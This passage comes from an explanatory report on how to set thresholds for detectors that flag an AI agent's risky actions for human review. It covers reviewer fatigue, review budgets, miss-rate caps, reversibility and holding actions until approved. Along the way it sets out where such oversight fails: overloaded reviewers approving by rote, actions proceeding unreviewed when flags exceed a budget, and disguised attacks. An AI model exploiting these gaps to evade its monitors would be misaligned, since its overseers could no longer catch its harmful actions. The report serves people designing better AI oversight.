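Finite values for M and F avoid this problem. Suppose one needless hold in 100,000 leads to a death, and one missed breakdown in 100 does. A miss is then 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The value placed on a life cancels out because it appears in both M and F. The cutoff for L becomes 2, close to the example's original threshold of 90% hits and 5% false alarms.

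The two probabilities vary by type of action. An agent about to delete old files can nearly always wait until morning, but one about to adjust a ventilator can't. A single threshold for both would be too lax for the files or too strict for the ventilator.

### When more flags stop fewer breakdowns

A flag prevents harm only if the reviewer responds correctly. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analyzed an automatic alarm and the operator who checks it as a single detection system. They showed that the threshold designers usually choose, which best balances hits and false alarms for the alarm alone, does not give the best performance for the alarm and operator together. They also showed that designers could improve that performance a lot by taking the operator's workload into account.

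Suppose the developer of the example agent can choose between two settings. The sensitive setting has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and the strict one has 70% and 0.5%. Suppose also that reviewers catch 30% of the real breakdowns in the sensitive setting's long queue and 80% of those in the strict setting's short one.

| Setting | Flags per day | Real breakdowns flagged | Reviewer catch rate | Breakdowns stopped | Breakdowns let through |
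|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 504 | 4.5 | 30% | 1.35 | 3.65 |
| Strict | 53 | 3.5 | 80% | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The strict setting stops twice as many breakdowns as the sensitive one, even though the detector misses three times as many at that setting. The sensitive setting stops more only if reviewers keep over 78% (3.5 / 4.5) of their catch rate when the queue grows nearly tenfold, from 53 flags to 504. Reviewers who catch 80% of the breakdowns in the shorter queue would have to catch more than 62% in the longer one.

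The catch rates in this comparison are invented, and the evidence on how far real ones fall is mixed. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but recent false alarms did not measurably slow the nurses in the larger Philadelphia study. The comparison also slightly favors the strict setting. On the bell curves used earlier, the same detector would have a hit rate of only 64% at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Reviewers would then stop about 2.5 breakdowns a day, still well above 1.35.

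The same reasoning gives a new rule for when one more flag is worth raising. Suppose an extra flag has probability p of being real, the reviewers' catch rate is c, and the queue already holds H real breakdowns. The extra flag gains p × c breakdowns stopped. If it also lowers the catch rate for the whole queue by d, it loses H × d. It helps only if

p > H × d / c

In the example, the catch rate falls by 50 percentage points over 451 extra flags, or about 0.11 points per flag if the decline is linear. At the strict setting, where H is 3.5 and c is 80%, an extra flag needs at least a 1 in 200 chance of being real. Under the cost rule with a million-to-one ratio, a chance of one in a million was enough.

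The cost of a miss does not appear in this new condition. A worse catastrophe increases the benefit of catching whatever breakdown the extra flag might reveal, but it increases by the same factor the harm from breakdowns the reviewer will overlook because of that flag. A developer therefore can't justify a large number of flags just by pointing out how terrible a miss would be. The condition assumes that unflagged actions go ahead and that reviewers get worse as the number of flags rises. If d is zero, the ordinary cost rule applies again.

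### A simulated guard for a coding agent

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tried to measure this trade-off for a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions go to a person. Turan wrote 125 actions and labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The set was deliberately hard, with disguised attacks and harmless commands that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of easily restored downloaded packages. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest.

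Turan then assigned a penalty of 1 point for sending a safe action to the reviewer, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. Escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty. The guard had to flag practically every safe action to avoid missing any dangerous ones.

Turan points out that this result depends on the 50-to-1 cost ratio. It depends at least as much on the base rate, since two-thirds of the actions were dangerous. With that base rate and the average cost of a miss in this set, the cost rule gives a cutoff for L of about 1/40, so the guard would let an action through only on very reassuring evidence. If one action in 2,000 were dangerous, the same costs would give a cutoff of about 90, and the guard would flag only the most suspicious actions.

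Three language models also labeled the actions, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, but disagreement among language models is at best a rough guide to how people would differ. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time, so the guard's measured miss rate partly depends on whose labels count as correct.

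Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer makes no mistakes until reaching a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan compared thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard missed them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

| Reviews before reliability starts to fall | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
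|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two-thirds to three-quarters of the actions. But this follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. If a simulated reviewer gets worse with every review, and the guard is better than chance at picking out danger, leaving the least suspicious actions unreviewed will usually help. Turan acknowledges this and proposes fitting the curve to real reviewers.

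The best shares to escalate are not a guide for real systems either. An agent doing ordinary work has far fewer dangerous actions than this set, so its best share would be much lower. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

### Deferring to a person who tires

Turan's guard uses one threshold throughout. FALCON, a system that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) present in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, changes its behavior as the reviewer tires. It uses learning to defer, a branch of machine learning in which a model decides case by case whether to answer or to hand the case to a person. Earlier methods treat that person as equally accurate all day.

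FALCON counts the cases the person has handled, so in training it can learn that handing over a case now makes the person less accurate on later ones, and reserve handovers for the cases that need them. The developer sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that go to the person. Training penalizes the model for leaving that range and rewards it for every correct answer, whether the model or the person gave it.

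The researchers also simulated the people, whose accuracy rose during a short warm-up, fell along an S-shaped curve, and recovered fully before the next session. The tests used four sets of images, including photographs of objects and slides of colon tissue. The score was accuracy averaged over every way of dividing the work, from all human to all AI. FALCON scored 74.0 on the object photographs, compared with 71.0 for the best competing method, and led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three sets.

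When the researchers trained every method for the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON's lead grew from 0.8 points with simulated people who stayed accurate to 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. It also beat the other methods when the simulated people followed a published curve for radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues note that people differ in how they tire and that difficult cases are more tiring than easy ones, but FALCON accounts for neither. For a splintering detector, a bigger limitation is that FALCON's reward counts every error equally, so a missed catastrophe would reduce the reward no more than a mislabeled photograph. FALCON also has to learn from cases with known answers, which are scarce when reviewers disagree about whether a concept broke down.

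### Capping the miss rate

A developer who can't quantify how bad a catastrophe would be can instead fix the highest acceptable miss rate and then minimize false alarms. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, show that choosing a threshold that meets the limit on sample data is unreliable. In each of 1,000 simulated datasets, they chose the threshold that kept the more serious error at or below 5% in that dataset. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true error rate below 5%, because a threshold can easily look better on a sample than it is.

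A developer can leave a safety margin when setting the threshold, using real examples of breakdowns that played no part in training the detector. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among 59 such examples. If more than 5% of all breakdowns scored below that threshold, the chance that all 59 would score at or above it is less than 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.8%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%. With fewer than 59 examples, no threshold set this way can give that assurance. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% requires 299 examples, and showing that it is at most 0.1% requires about 3,000.

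These examples are hard to collect. Using only breakdowns that the detector flagged would leave out the ones it misses. If one decision in 2,000 involves a breakdown, reviewers would have to read about 118,000 randomly chosen decisions to find 59. At two minutes each, that is about two years of work for one person. The reviewer would also have to recognize every breakdown.

Tong and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of mass killings by states. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing. For their best model, they suggest that 20% might be a reasonable upper limit on the miss rate, with 90% confidence, if political scientists want a false alarm rate of no more than 40%. At those limits, about 2% of the model's warnings would be correct. They could not set a limit of 5%, because at that confidence it requires 45 held-back observations that preceded a killing, and the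 method held back only 30 of the 60.

A cap on the detector's miss rate is most useful when the kinds of breakdown are known and examples are plentiful. Its main weakness is that it assumes new cases resemble old ones, an assumption that also limits the calibrated requests for help in KnowNo. The cap doesn't count breakdowns that the detector flags but reviewers overlook. At a 1% miss rate, the example detector raises 2,740 false alarms a day, and reviewers may overlook far more than 1% of the breakdowns flagged among them.

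### Capping the review load

The opposite policy sets the threshold by how many flags reviewers can read, such as 240 per person in a working day. If the detector sends the day's 240 most suspicious decisions, the queue will contain about 4.1 of the 5 real breakdowns, assuming the earlier bell curves. Reading 240 flags picked at random from the sensitive setting's 504 would turn up only about 2.1.

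*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues for reviewing actions selectively, because reviewing every action equally looks thorough but leaves less scrutiny for each one. It cites one comparison in which targeted escalation raised the hit rate for hidden misbehavior by about 15% at a 1% false alarm rate, and warns that the gain may not hold at other thresholds.

A fixed budget is dangerous when the base rate jumps. Suppose the agent starts work in an unfamiliar field and meets 500 breakdowns a day instead of 5. The reviewer still sees only 240 flags, so the agent goes ahead in at least 260 of those cases without review.

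The AI should therefore do less when flags exceed the budget. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, and recommend slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds it. They suggest checking whether the limit is realistic by tracking how long reviewers spend on each item and how many planted errors they catch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes fixing the escalation rate in advance, and narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver if there is a flood of escalations. It also proposes recording each approval under a named person, which would make rote approvals traceable but wouldn't improve the review. Neither source reports testing its proposals in real use.

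### Flagging only what cannot be undone

Developers can also shorten the review queue by considering whether an action is reversible. Reid and colleagues would let automated policies handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for actions that are irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or uncertain, or that affect the outside world.

Suppose 1 in 20 of the agent's decisions is irreversible, and breakdowns are as common among these as among the rest. That leaves 500 decisions a day to check, with a real breakdown about every four days. The developer can now use the low threshold, which catches 99% of breakdowns. It would produce about 137 false alarms a day, which would take less than five hours to read, and would miss a breakdown in an irreversible decision about once every 400 days.

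The weakness is that the concept of "irreversible" can also break down. An edit to a patient's record looks reversible because a hospital's AI can correct it at any time, but the harm may be permanent if a doctor prescribes a drug because of a wrong entry. Many small reversible steps can also add up to something nobody can undo, such as a gradual release of private information. An action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the problem in time, and in the example, the AI would act without review in nearly five breakdowns a day.

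### Holding by default

Whether a flagged action proceeds before anyone reviews it matters as much as the threshold. If it proceeds, an overloaded reviewer lets breakdowns through, but if it waits, the overload causes delay instead.

Suppose one reviewer reads a random 240 of the 504 flags at the sensitive setting and catches 80% of the breakdowns among them. If the unread actions stay on hold, about 0.9 breakdowns a day get through, of which the detector missed 0.5 and the reviewer wrongly approved 0.4. This is less than half of the 2.2 that get through at the strict setting in the earlier comparison. However, holding the unread actions also blocks about 262 harmless ones a day, or 2.6% of the agent's work.

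Holding by default is the best choice when a delay does little harm, but some systems have no safe way to wait. The Korean Air flight could not have stopped in the air while someone reviewed a warning. The backlog also grows by 264 flags each working day. After two weeks, a manager may tell reviewers to clear it, and they may start approving by rote. The people who depend on the agent may press for an exemption, as at Guam, where the warning system lost most of its coverage because of nuisance alarms.

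### Improving the detector first

Every threshold in this section is a compromise because breakdowns and harmless work overlap in the detector's scores. Swets and colleagues distinguish choosing a better threshold from improving accuracy, which reduces that overlap. In the code reviewer built by Trębacz and colleagues, a newer model had higher precision and recall than an older one with the same access to the project. Two-stage classifiers, such as those in Anthropic's misuse filters, can make a more accurate check practical by running it only on suspicious cases.

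A splintering detector would have to improve a lot to miss only 1% of breakdowns with 50 false alarms a day. In the example, the centers of the two bell curves are 2.9 standard deviations apart, so the detector ranks a random breakdown above a random harmless decision 98% of the time. Epic's first sepsis model ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time. To meet the target, the curves would have to be 4.9 standard deviations apart, which would raise the detector's 98% to more than 99.9%.

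A stronger model may not be enough. When Turan gave the guard a more capable language model, the guard could safely let a few actions through without review, but most of the hard cases still needed a person. Additional information may help more, as it did when Caper showed its reviewer what a command had done.

Developers can measure a detector's improvement only on breakdowns they already know about. It may get much better at catching these while its hit rate on new kinds stays the same. If the AI is already in use, new kinds will keep occurring while developers work on the detector, so they still have to decide what happens to each flag.
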